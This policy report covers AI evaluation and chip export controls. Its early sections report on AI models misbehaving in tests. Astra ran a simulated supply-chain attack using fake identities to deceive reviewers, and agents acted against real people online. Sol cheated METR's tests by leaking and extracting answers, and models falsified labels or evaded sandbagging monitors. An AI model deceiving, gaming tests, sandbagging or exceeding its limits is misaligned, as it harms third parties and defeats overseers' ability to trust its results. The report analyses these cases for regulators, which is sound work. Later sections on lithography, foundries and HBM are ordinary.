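According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, AISI gave GPT-6 Astra a difficult cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network, along with a summary of earlier failed attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that another language model answered each of Astra's commands with the reply a real computer might have given, so Astra could not reach any real system. AISI ran the exercise without OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are filters that normally block hacking.

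The exercise called for an attack on listed targets. In some runs, Astra instead attacked outside software. This is called a supply-chain attack because the victim later installs the compromised software. Astra wrote malicious code for an open-source project and invented identities to submit it. It won the trust of the project's simulated reviewers with harmless contributions, and used more fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. A run counted as a completed attack if the project accepted the malicious code.

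Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports completion rates of 29.2% for Astra, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did, and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

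The result depended heavily on the wording of the task. According to OpenAI, Astra showed the out-of-scope behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. If a law allowed such behaviour in at most 1% of runs, Astra would have failed with the first instructions and passed with the second. The 12% comes from a document that OpenAI first published on 3 September, and AISI published its own account on 28 September. The 29.2% may come from a different set of runs or a different way of counting.

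The test is good evidence that Astra can plan and carry out a long deception without being asked to, and that it did so more often than its predecessors under the same conditions. It is a poor guide to how often Astra would do this in ordinary use, because OpenAI's filters were off, the exercise already involved hacking, and the reviewers were simulated. Real software maintainers might be harder or easier to fool.

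An accident at AISI suggests that the behaviour isn't confined to simulations. In July 2026 AISI discovered that agents in one of its cyber exercises had acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. It found 19 such actions across 10 of the exercise's 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, but had not explicitly told them how they could and couldn't use it, which OpenAI reports as a possible contributing cause. Any regulator that tests models with their safeguards off will need a very secure place to do it.

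The results of pure ability tests also depend on the set-up. On 1 December AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences, in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Flaws in the set-up made the task easier. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines, one important Windows protection was off, and nobody was watching the network for intruders. But AISI noted that better tools, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve the models' results.

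### METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures ability with a "time horizon". It gives a model more than 100 software tasks and knows roughly how long each takes a skilled person, from a few minutes to a whole day. It then fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and b sets how steeply the model's success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the length of task that the model completes half the time, since the formula gives one half when t equals h.

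In June 2026 METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol this way and got three very different results, because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests it had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

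| How METR scored the cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

The figures in the table come from METR (2026). Excluding attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks, which show where a model's success rate begins to fall. This left little information about that point, so the success curve could cross 50% almost anywhere, and the interval's upper end is more than five years of full-time work. Counting those attempts as successes pushed the estimate far beyond the longest task in the set.

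METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement, and a legal limit based on them would be hard to defend. If a law required special permission to release any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, a working week, Sol would be well below the limit under METR's usual rule and far above it under either alternative. A developer's lawyers could fairly question the usual rule, since breaking into a test also takes skill. Even under that rule, the confidence interval reaches the limit.

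Other models also try to cheat. According to The Decoder, AISI found attempts by all five OpenAI and Anthropic models it checked in cyber tests, at rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Evaluators can write stricter instructions and repair the bugs, but METR believes the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat. A statutory limit would therefore need to specify the prompts and scoring rules as well as the number, and someone would have to revise them constantly.

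METR still judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, based on other test scores from OpenAI and the general trend in AI progress. A regulator could use such expert judgement as evidence, provided it knew how independent the experts were. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but it warns readers not to treat the work as "robust formal oversight", because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on private information.

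### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises, or suspects, that it is being tested. It threatens every result above, because a regulator wants to know how the model behaves when it is not being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during the test, and regulators took years to catch it. An AI model could also behave differently during tests, without anyone deliberately programming it to.

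Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found that Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% of samples at the high setting. These figures, from OpenAI's system card, cover only what the models wrote in their chain of thought, the working notes they produce before answering. Astra's figures may be too low, since OpenAI also found that its notes are shorter than those of GPT-5.6 Sol and often leave out relevant evidence.

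Apollo's other tests of Astra found low rates of misbehaviour, but Apollo concluded that these were not substantial evidence either way, because the model was aware of being tested and testing lasted only three days. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, against 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. An official who saw only the falsification rates would probably have been reassured.

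Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In AISI's supply-chain test, Astra often considered that its environment might be simulated and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly worked out that nobody could get hurt, the 29.2% is much weaker evidence of how it would act in the real world. AISI was still studying this when OpenAI published the system card. However, in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they acted outside their permitted limits, so a model's belief that it is in a test offers little protection.

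Models may also hide their abilities. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform in evaluations, the model could do so without being caught by monitors built to detect deliberate underperformance. OpenAI hasn't reported that Astra does this unprompted, but a law that burdens developers whose models score highly would give them a reason not to check thoroughly.

More realistic tests and records of how models behave in actual use would help. METR argues that testing before release cannot show whether a model has merely learned to evade monitoring, and that checking this requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. The Commission can demand some of this access. The Illinois auditor may be able to read the developer's records if they count as reasonably necessary for the audit.

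### Attested evaluation

Access of that kind worries developers, because anyone who obtains a model's weights can run it. Evaluators have secrets as well. If a developer sees the questions in advance, it can train the model to answer them. Attested evaluation tries to protect both sides by running the test inside a trusted execution environment, the sealed-off part of a processor whose software a distant party can check through remote attestation. A typical design works like this:

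1. The developer and the auditor agree on a test program, including the scoring rules and the number of attempts. Both inspect its code and compute its fingerprint.
2. They start the program in the sealed environment, and both sides use attestation to check that the chip is running the agreed version.
3. The developer sends the model's weights in encrypted form, and the auditor does the same with the questions. Only the sealed program can decrypt them.
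4. The program computes a fingerprint of the weights, puts the questions to the model and scores the answers.
5. The program issues a certificate with the score and the fingerprints of the model and the test. It signs the certificate with a key that exists only inside the environment, then erases the weights and the questions.
6. A regulator verifies the signature. To confirm that customers are getting the same model, it can later ask the developer's servers to attest that they have loaded weights with the same fingerprint.

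Without the last step, a developer could submit a safer version of its model for testing and sell a different one. But changing a single weight produces a new fingerprint, so every small update would need either a new test or a rule about which changes are harmless.

Researchers have built working small-scale prototypes. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl et al., 2025) describes running standard benchmarks on a Llama 3.1 model inside Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which have ordinary processors but no AI chips, so the method is far too slow for a leading model. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, ran a pilot with Anthropic and AISI that used GPT-2, a tiny public model from 2019, in place of a secret one.

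Speed should be less of a problem on AI chips with a built-in secure mode. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), Jianwei Zhu and colleagues measured an overhead below 7% for most typical language-model queries on an H100, and almost none for larger models and longer texts. Most of the delay came from encrypting data moving to and from the chip. Model size is a harder problem. In 16-bit form, the weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes, but a server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory on its AI chips, so the sealed environment would have to span several servers, and every connection between them would need protection.

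Anyone with physical access to the hardware can also attack it. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that uses less than $1,000 of equipment to read the traffic between a processor and its memory. They extracted attestation keys from Intel and AMD server processors and showed that an attacker could use those keys to undermine Nvidia's attestation too. A developer that hosts the test on its own machines could forge a good score this way, and an auditor that hosts it could steal the model. Running the test at a guarded site that neither side controls would be safer.

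A more basic limitation is that the signature proves only that a particular program gave a particular file a particular score, not that the test was any good. AISI and METR learned most of what they know about Astra and Sol by reading records of what the models had done. A sealed program that returned only a score would have certified one of METR's three figures and given no sign that the other two existed. The program could also release transcripts, but these might reveal the questions or the developer's methods. For now, attested evaluation suits short tests with fixed answers much better than the long, open-ended exercises in which the worrying behaviour has appeared.

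### Failed evaluations and the supply of chips

No law in force in the EU or the United States appears to tie a failed evaluation to the supply of chips. The Commission can at most take a model off the European market, but the developer keeps its data centres and can still order more hardware and offer the model elsewhere. Illinois can only fine the developer. BIS could in principle make a safety test a condition of an export licence, but this would not affect the American developers that train most of the leading models, since they can buy chips at home without a licence.

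## Export controls on lithography machines

Controls on chipmaking machines aim to limit how many advanced chips China can make for itself. The United States and its allies have concentrated on lithography, where China is far behind ASML.

### How EUV differs from DUV

A lithography machine shines light onto a patterned plate, called a mask, and uses lenses or mirrors to project a shrunken image of the pattern onto the wafer. It then shifts the wafer and repeats the exposure until it has covered the whole surface. The finest line it can print in one exposure is roughly

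line width = k × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the optics focus on the wafer. The factor k covers everything else, such as the light-sensitive coating, and can't fall below 0.25 for tightly packed lines. The best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, called immersion machines, hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture to 1.35. With a k of 0.3 and a wavelength of 193 nanometres, their narrowest lines are about 43 nanometres wide. Most extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines have an aperture of 0.33, but their wavelength of 13.5 nanometres reduces the line width to about 12 nanometres at the same k.

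EUV light is very hard to produce. Inside the machine, a powerful laser hits tens of thousands of tiny tin droplets every second, turning each into plasma, a hot, electrically charged gas that gives off the light. The German company Trumpf makes the lasers. ASML spent more than 20 years developing the light source with Trumpf and the American company Cymer, which it bought in 2013, according to The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*. Commercial machines now produce more than 600 watts of EUV light.

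Almost every material absorbs this light, including glass and air. The machine therefore works in a vacuum and steers the light with extremely smooth mirrors from another German company, Zeiss. Each mirror has dozens of thin layers of molybdenum and silicon but reflects only about 70% of the light. After ten reflections about 3% is left (0.7^10 ≈ 0.03), so the source has to be very bright.

ASML's Japanese rivals, Nikon and Canon, gave up on EUV before it worked commercially. ASML carried on with help from its biggest customers, Intel, TSMC and Samsung, which bought shares in it in 2012 and paid for some of the research. A new competitor would need its own equivalents of Zeiss, Trumpf and Cymer, and years of experience fixing faults in customers' factories. Nikon is ASML's only established rival in immersion DUV machines.

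### Dutch, American and Japanese controls

ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China. In 2019 the Dutch government, under heavy US pressure, blocked what would have been the first sale, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Chinese chipmakers turned to DUV machines, which they could still buy.

In October 2022 BIS began to require licences for American tools going to Chinese plants that made advanced chips, such as processors of the 14-nanometre generation or better. It also barred American citizens and residents from helping such plants without a licence, and US toolmakers pulled their engineers out within days. These rules left Dutch and Japanese companies largely free to keep selling, so Washington pressed their governments to impose controls too. Japan began requiring licences to export 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, and the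 Netherlands did the same in September for ASML's more advanced immersion machines, the NXT:2000i and later models.

BIS went further in October 2023. It claimed authority over two older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, if they were bound for advanced Chinese plants and contained any American parts. The Dutch government took over the licensing of both in September 2024. That December, BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment but exempted the Netherlands and Japan. The United States had made no substantive update to its chip and tool controls since then, according to a June 2026 analysis, ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*

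ASML could still sell many immersion machines to Chinese plants that make older types of chip. Chinese companies bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and over 300 are now running in China, according to IO+.

### Making advanced chips with DUV

The narrowest wires in a chip of the "7-nanometre" generation are about 20 nanometres wide (the name is a marketing label). A DUV machine can't print such lines in one exposure, so chipmakers use multiple patterning. A common version doubles the number of lines:

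1. The machine prints lines 40 nanometres wide and 40 apart, and the chipmaker etches them down to half their width.
2. The chipmaker coats the wafer with a thin film and etches most of it away, so that the film remains only along the two sides of each line.
3. It removes the original lines, which leaves two thin walls for each of them.
4. It uses the walls as a stencil to etch the layer below. That layer now has lines 20 nanometres wide, twice as many as the machine printed.

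Repeating the process gives four lines for each one printed. The chipmaker then needs more exposures to cut the lines wherever the circuit has a gap. TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips in 2018 with DUV alone, so the method was well proven before the Chinese foundry SMIC adopted it.

Every extra step takes time and can introduce defects, and successive exposures have to line up to within a few nanometres. A simple model of yield, the share of chips that work, is

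yield = e^(−A × D)

where A is the chip's area and D the number of fatal defects per unit of area. SMIC doesn't publish its yields. If industry insiders are right that about 40% of the AI processors it makes for Huawei are usable, compared with the usual 80%, the formula gives an average of 0.92 fatal defects per chip at SMIC and 0.22 elsewhere. SMIC would then have about four times as many defects on a chip of the same size, though some of them may come from inexperience or other tools.

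Multiple patterning also takes more machine time. For example, if a layer needs four DUV exposures instead of one EUV exposure, and only half as many of the finished chips work, each working chip takes eight times as many exposures for that layer. China can make advanced chips this way, but the number of immersion machines it has limits how many. For this reason, many American lawmakers want to stop the sale of DUV machines to China too.

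### Talks first, then US controls abroad

They are pursuing this through the MATCH Act, which negotiators have agreed to include in the defence bill, though they have not yet published the final wording. In the version Eastland describes, US officials would first negotiate with allies and then apply American controls abroad.

The earlier drafts give the details. Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced the bill in the House, and a committee text from April, Baumgartner (2026), in *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170*, gives US agencies 90 days to list the "key chokepoint" equipment and the Chinese plants that make advanced chips. One thing they must consider is whether China already makes comparable equipment in high volume. Meanwhile, US diplomats ask the Netherlands, Japan and other supplier countries for two kinds of control:

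- For chokepoint equipment, a licence requirement for all of China, with a presumption of denial.
- For the listed plants, the same treatment of a much wider range of goods, plus a licence requirement for servicing.

Under the House's bill, if an allied country hasn't adopted both within 240 days, the Commerce Department must impose them itself on goods from that country. It can extend the deadline once by up to 60 days. The Senate's bill allows 150 days, with a possible 90-day extension, according to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026). If the president signed the defence bill at the end of December, the US controls would take effect between late May and late August 2027 on the Senate's timetable, or between late August and late October on the House's.

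The bill has become less strict since April. The original version placed a countrywide ban on immersion DUV machines and on cryogenic etching tools, which carve deep holes at very low temperatures. An amendment dropped the etching tools, according to *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* (Tom's Hardware). A later House text, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Baumgartner, 2026), exempts existing plants in China from the countrywide controls if their owners are based outside the countries of concern.

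Under the latest concession, Eastland reports, companies such as ASML will need US permission to maintain restricted machines in China. Earlier provisions would have stopped them from doing so altogether. How much the change helps ASML depends on how officials treat its applications. The Senate's bill also provided for licences, but with a policy of denying them. The House committee text requires officials to certify that they review servicing licences "under the same standard" as exports to the listed plants, which means a presumption of denial. Unless the final text changes that standard, the licence requirement could work much like a ban.

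The Dutch government rejected the US compromise on the MATCH Act, according to tradingcenter.it's *ASML, l’Olanda respinge il compromesso USA sul MATCH Act*, which relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December. The government still wants to stop the bill and would consider how to resist its application if Congress passes it.

### Servicing, parts and components

A ban on sales slows the building of new plants but does not affect the machines that China already has. These machines need spare parts, software updates and regular adjustment, and ASML provides much of this support. Without it, they would probably break down more often and align exposures less accurately, which is especially harmful in multiple patterning. Restrictions on servicing could therefore reduce output from existing plants.

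ChinaTalk calls servicing a major gap in the current controls. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are not allowed to service advanced Chinese plants, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still are. Nobody outside the industry seems to know how long an immersion machine would keep working without servicing from ASML. Chinese chipmakers have had years to stockpile parts and train their own technicians, and they could use parts from some machines to repair others.

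The United States has influence over machines made in other countries through the American components in them. The House committee text lists examples of such components, including DUV light sources, lasers, optics and the electrostatic chucks that hold a wafer flat. If the Dutch government refuses to block a sale, BIS could restrict what ASML does with the American components it buys. The text also covers foreign goods with any controlled American content, and even goods that contain a chip made with American technology, as nearly every modern machine does. The rules might also reach ASML's German suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf, according to UA.News' *Премьер Нидерландов раскритиковал MATCH Act США*.

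A Chinese company that can assemble a lithography machine may still depend on a foreign laser or lens. The House text states that such companies should not benefit from American or allied components. Withholding those components could delay a Chinese replacement for ASML's machines, but it also gives China a reason to develop its own components.

### China's own lithography machines

China has begun to produce its own immersion DUV machines and is moving towards limited commercial use (Li, *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, July 2026). *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, August 2026) puts Chinese output at five lithography machines a year, against ASML's 130. At five a year, replacing 300 imported machines would take 60 years. Output will probably rise, but Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in South Korea,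 said in October that he had not yet heard of mass production with a Chinese DUV machine announced a few years earlier. Chinese companies have done much better with etching and deposition machines.

The most advanced known Chinese EUV project is a prototype in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a team including former ASML engineers had completed it early that year. It can generate EUV light, but as of October 2026 it had not produced a working chip.

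Several start-ups are working on light sources alone. Langdao Silex, founded in 2024, showed one in Shanghai this autumn but didn't switch it on. The company claimed an output of more than 15 watts, while a commercial machine needs about 500. The real gap is probably larger, because Langdao seems to measure the light at the plasma, whereas ASML measures it after a mirror has collected it, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. Another start-up, EUVIC Optics, has built a prototype and plans to use solid-state lasers instead of the carbon dioxide lasers common in the industry. It raised about $7 million in November, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (2026), while ASML spends more than €4 billion a year on research.

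| Who made the estimate | What should happen | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese government (target) | The Shenzhen project produces chips | 2028 |
| People familiar with the project | The same | 2030 |
| Langdao Silex | Its light source is ready for the market | 2029 to 2031 |
| Experts whom the Korea Herald consulted | China has a viable EUV machine | Probably not before late 2036 |

The first two estimates come from Reuters, via The Tribune, and the last comes from *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026). The estimates are for different events, so they conflict less than they seem to. A laboratory might make a few chips in 2030 and still need years to build machines that run day and night. ASML's demonstration machines had light sources of about 10 watts in 2007, and the first commercial chips made with EUV came out in 2019. China's engineers might be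 quicker, because they know which approach works and some of them learned it at ASML. Those who announce progress also have reasons to exaggerate. Ahn suggested to the Korea Herald that China may hope to persuade the United States and its allies to lift their restrictions, and another Korean professor said that prototypes attract funding.

Huawei is also trying to manage with less advanced lithography. Its executive Richard Yu confirmed in October that China was developing EUV equipment but gave no date, according to iXBT's *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). He also promoted Logic Folding, a design method that shortens signal paths and packs transistors more densely. Huawei expects to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031. Even if it does, denser designs don't remove the defects that come with multiple patterning.

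### Objections from ASML and its allies

ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, argued in October that the new restrictions would speed up China's development of competing technology. This may be the most serious objection to the bill. Lithography machines improve through years of use in factories, and chipmakers that can buy from ASML have little reason to accept an inferior Chinese machine. A ban would give Chinese toolmakers the customers and experience they lack. Cutting off maintenance might also encourage copying, since a chipmaker that can't get a machine serviced has less to lose by taking it apart.

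John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, replies that Beijing will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and push ASML out of the market in any case. China did set up a large state fund for its chip industry in 2014, well before the Dutch blocked EUV. In seven years without access to EUV machines, it has built one prototype, which has produced no chips. But Dassen's argument is stronger for immersion DUV, because China already makes a few of those machines and a guaranteed market could help it make many more.

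The commercial loss would be large. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales this year, down from 29.1% in 2025. IO+ cites estimates of up to $9 billion in sales at risk, far more than the $1 billion to $1.5 billion usually cited for servicing. Lower revenue could leave ASML with less money to develop the next generation of machines, which American and Taiwanese chipmakers also need. The bill's supporters want fair competition between toolmakers, since American firms have already had to give up much of their business in China. ASML can probably sell some of the machines elsewhere while the AI boom lasts, though perhaps not the older models.

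European governments object mainly to the United States deciding what ASML can sell. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" and that there was "no leakage" under existing European controls, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies' expense*). Šefčovič may well be right about leakage, since Chinese companies could buy most of their DUV machines legally. ASML could also face conflicting laws, because China adopted decrees this year that threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. Many observers expect China to retaliate by restricting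 exports of raw materials.

The United States can answer that it has given its allies several years to match its rules, and that the House text lets it lift its own controls for any country that does. But the controls on EUV and DUV machines have relied on Dutch officials, who know ASML's business and issue its licences. If the United States overrules them, they may be less willing to help with the next restriction. European toolmakers will also have a strong reason to redesign their machines without American parts, though they would probably need many years to replace Cymer's light sources.

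### From a refused machine to fewer chips

Blocking the sale of a lithography machine takes years to affect AI development. A chipmaker needs months to install and adjust a new machine and several more to make a batch of chips, and a developer then has to assemble a cluster and train a model. Machines already imported can run for decades if someone maintains them. The 2019 Dutch decision didn't stop SMIC from making AI processors, but it made them scarcer and more expensive, and SMIC's disadvantage should grow as TSMC moves to finer processes. Restrictions on servicing might take effect within months, but they would affect everything a plant produces.

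The proposed controls would also affect companies that have nothing to do with AI. The same immersion machine can print chips for phones, cars or medical scanners, and a chipmaker can switch it between products from one month to the next. According to *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, a summary of the original bill from Rep. Baumgartner's office, the countrywide ban covers tools for "advanced and legacy chips". A Chinese maker of car chips would therefore lose access to new immersion machines, as SMIC would.

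Officials can exempt a plant because of who owns it, as the June text does, but they can't make an exception for a careful AI developer, because a single plant supplies many customers and ASML can't know who will use the chips or how they will test their models. A Chinese developer that tests its models thoroughly for dangerous abilities would therefore face the same chip shortage as one that doesn't test at all.

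## Foundries and memory: the TSMC chips that reached Huawei

A Chinese company doesn't need a lithography machine in China if a foundry abroad will make its chips. US rules have barred TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei since 2020, yet Huawei apparently obtained millions of TSMC's processor dies (pieces of silicon cut from a wafer and packaged into chips) through an intermediary.

### How the dies reached Huawei

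In 2019 the US government put Huawei on its Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. A year later it extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that foreign foundries made for Huawei, and TSMC stopped supplying the company. According to a Reuters report relayed by TechSpot, Huawei then gave chip designs to Sophgo, a Chinese design firm that wasn't on the list, and Sophgo passed them to TSMC. John Moolenaar wrote in an August letter for the House Select Committee on China (2026) that Sophgo ordered the dies in 2023 and 2024 as if they were its own products. Sophgo has denied doing any business with Huawei.

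TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronics apart, made the discovery when it examined the Ascend 910B processor in one of Huawei's Atlas 300T A2 training cards, according to Asia Times. Under an electron microscope, analysts can tell which foundry made a chip because each manufacturing process spaces transistors and wires differently. TechInsights told TSMC before publishing, and TSMC notified the US Commerce Department in October 2024, as The Japan Times (2024) reported. TSMC confirmed this publicly on 23 October, according to the Taipei Times (2024).

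*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the number of dies TSMC had delivered by then at more than 2 million. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* cites a CSIS estimate of "as many as" 2 million, so it isn't clear whether the number is a minimum or a maximum. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates more than 2.9 million, which would be enough for 2.9 million 910Bs or half as many of the newer 910C, which has two dies. Moolenaar's letter, citing SemiAnalysis, values the wafers at roughly $500 million, or about $170 a die if the 2.9 million count is right.

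TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, and in November 2024 the Commerce Department told TSMC to stop shipping certain advanced AI chips to Chinese customers. BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025. TSMC could be fined more than $1 billion, since the penalty can reach twice the value of the illegal sales. Moolenaar still described the fine as "potential" nearly two years after the discovery.

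After losing its supplier, Huawei still had the dies it had already obtained. A year later, TechInsights found TSMC dies in several samples of the 910C, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025).

### What a foundry can see

A foundry receives a design file that describes the shapes to print in each layer of the chip. It also knows who is paying, which manufacturing process the customer wants, how large the die is, how many wafers to make and where to send them. From the process and the size, it can estimate the number of transistors:

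approximate transistor count = transistor density × die area

The density is the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre. TSMC's 7-nanometre process can fit roughly 90 million, so a die of 600 square millimetres would count as having 54 billion transistors.

The foundry has a much harder time telling what the chip is for. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) acknowledges that a chip's performance is difficult to judge from a design file, and that a contract may forbid the foundry to analyse the file. If another company does the packaging, the foundry can't be sure whether its dies will be packaged alone or alongside HBM. It also can't know who will own the finished chip a year later or what they will run on it.

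Before 2025, foundries relied heavily on what customers told them. In October 2023, BIS told foundries to be suspicious of any product with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, but it later concluded that a chip with fewer transistors could also exceed its performance limits. A dishonest customer could order dies with just under 50 billion transistors each and have someone else combine several in a package.

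### The presumption about advanced chips

The January 2025 rule, usually called the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, made the foundry assume the worst. When a foundry or packaging company exports a logic chip made with a 16/14-nanometre process or anything more advanced, it must presume that the chip is a restricted AI chip for data centres. It can overcome the presumption in three ways:

1. **A trusted designer.** BIS approved 33 companies at the start, including Nvidia, Apple and MediaTek. Other designers count as "authorized" if they have their headquarters in Taiwan or certain other countries, mostly US allies, have no Chinese parent, and agree to give the foundry information about themselves. The foundry reports this information and their orders to BIS every quarter.
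2. **Packaging by the foundry.** The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and attests that the package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.
3. **Packaging by an approved company.** One of 24 companies on a BIS list, such as ASE or Amkor, packages the chip and makes the same attestation.

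The limit of 30 billion transistors corresponds to about 330 square millimetres of silicon at 7 nanometres. The H100 has 80 billion transistors. The limit applies to the whole package, so a customer can't get around it by splitting a large processor into four small dies.

Sophgo would have struggled to get its order past this rule. As a Chinese company, it could be neither approved nor authorised, and a trusted packager would have had to vouch for the size of the finished chip. A front company in Taiwan or Europe would have a better chance. The foundry has to vet an authorised designer with a questionnaire that covers, for example, whether the final destination is a freight forwarder and whether anyone seems to be overpaying, but a careful smuggler can prepare for such questions. This route was due to narrow after 13 April 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the deadline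 to 31 December 2026. After that, designers will have to apply for full approval and can remain authorised for only 180 days after applying.

The rule also had a legal weakness. Its worldwide licence requirement first appeared in the AI Diffusion Rule, and BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that regulation. A foundry could therefore argue that it no longer needed a licence to send unpackaged dies to an unapproved designer in, say, Malaysia. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, warned in June 2026 that front companies could still order custom chips, and the senators Jim Banks and Andy Kim asked BIS to address the problem, according to the Miami Herald. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, raised the same concern in July, and Moolenaar did so in August. As far as Moolenaar's committee knew, TSMC and the other foundries were still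 following the rule.

### What changed in November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this gap in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule mainly about overseas data centres that took effect on 19 November. BIS now requires a licence to send restricted AI chips anywhere in the world if their designer is neither approved nor authorised. The requirement no longer depends on the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS formally withdrew at the same time.

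According to The National Law Review (2026), the new rule also removes the two packaging routes for any designer that is located, or has its ultimate parent, in a country that already faced licence requirements for AI chips, or in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. For example, a Singaporean firm with a Chinese parent might order a 7-nanometre chip with 25 billion transistors. In October, a statement from ASE about the chip's size would have been enough, but the foundry now needs a licence.

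The change seems to cover ordinary products too. In 2025 Xiaomi introduced a phone processor that TSMC had made with about 19 billion transistors, well below the limit. Xiaomi is Chinese, so a foundry would probably need a licence to make a successor, even though phones aren't used to train large AI models. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), Israeli designers can't qualify as authorised, so any that BIS hasn't already approved face immediate disruption. 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, reports that the change is also affecting Samsung's foundry business and Korean packaging companies, which used the packaging route to handle orders from third countries quickly.

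### High-bandwidth memory

Even with enough dies, Huawei can't build a competitive AI processor without high-bandwidth memory (HBM). To produce each token, a language model has to read all the weights it uses from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits per weight takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on two H100s. Together they can read 6.7 terabytes a second, so reading the weights once takes about 21 milliseconds, while the calculations for one token take less than a tenth of a millisecond. Operators waste less processor time by answering many users at once, but memory speed still limits how fast each user gets an answer.

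HBM is fast because thousands of vertical connections run through each stack of memory chips, and more than a thousand data lines link the stack to the processor. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all HBM, so governments have about as few companies to deal with as they do in advanced logic.

US controls on AI hardware had concentrated on processors until December 2024, as Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains. That month the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added HBM, including stacks made in South Korea. BIS rates the memory by

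memory bandwidth density = bandwidth / area

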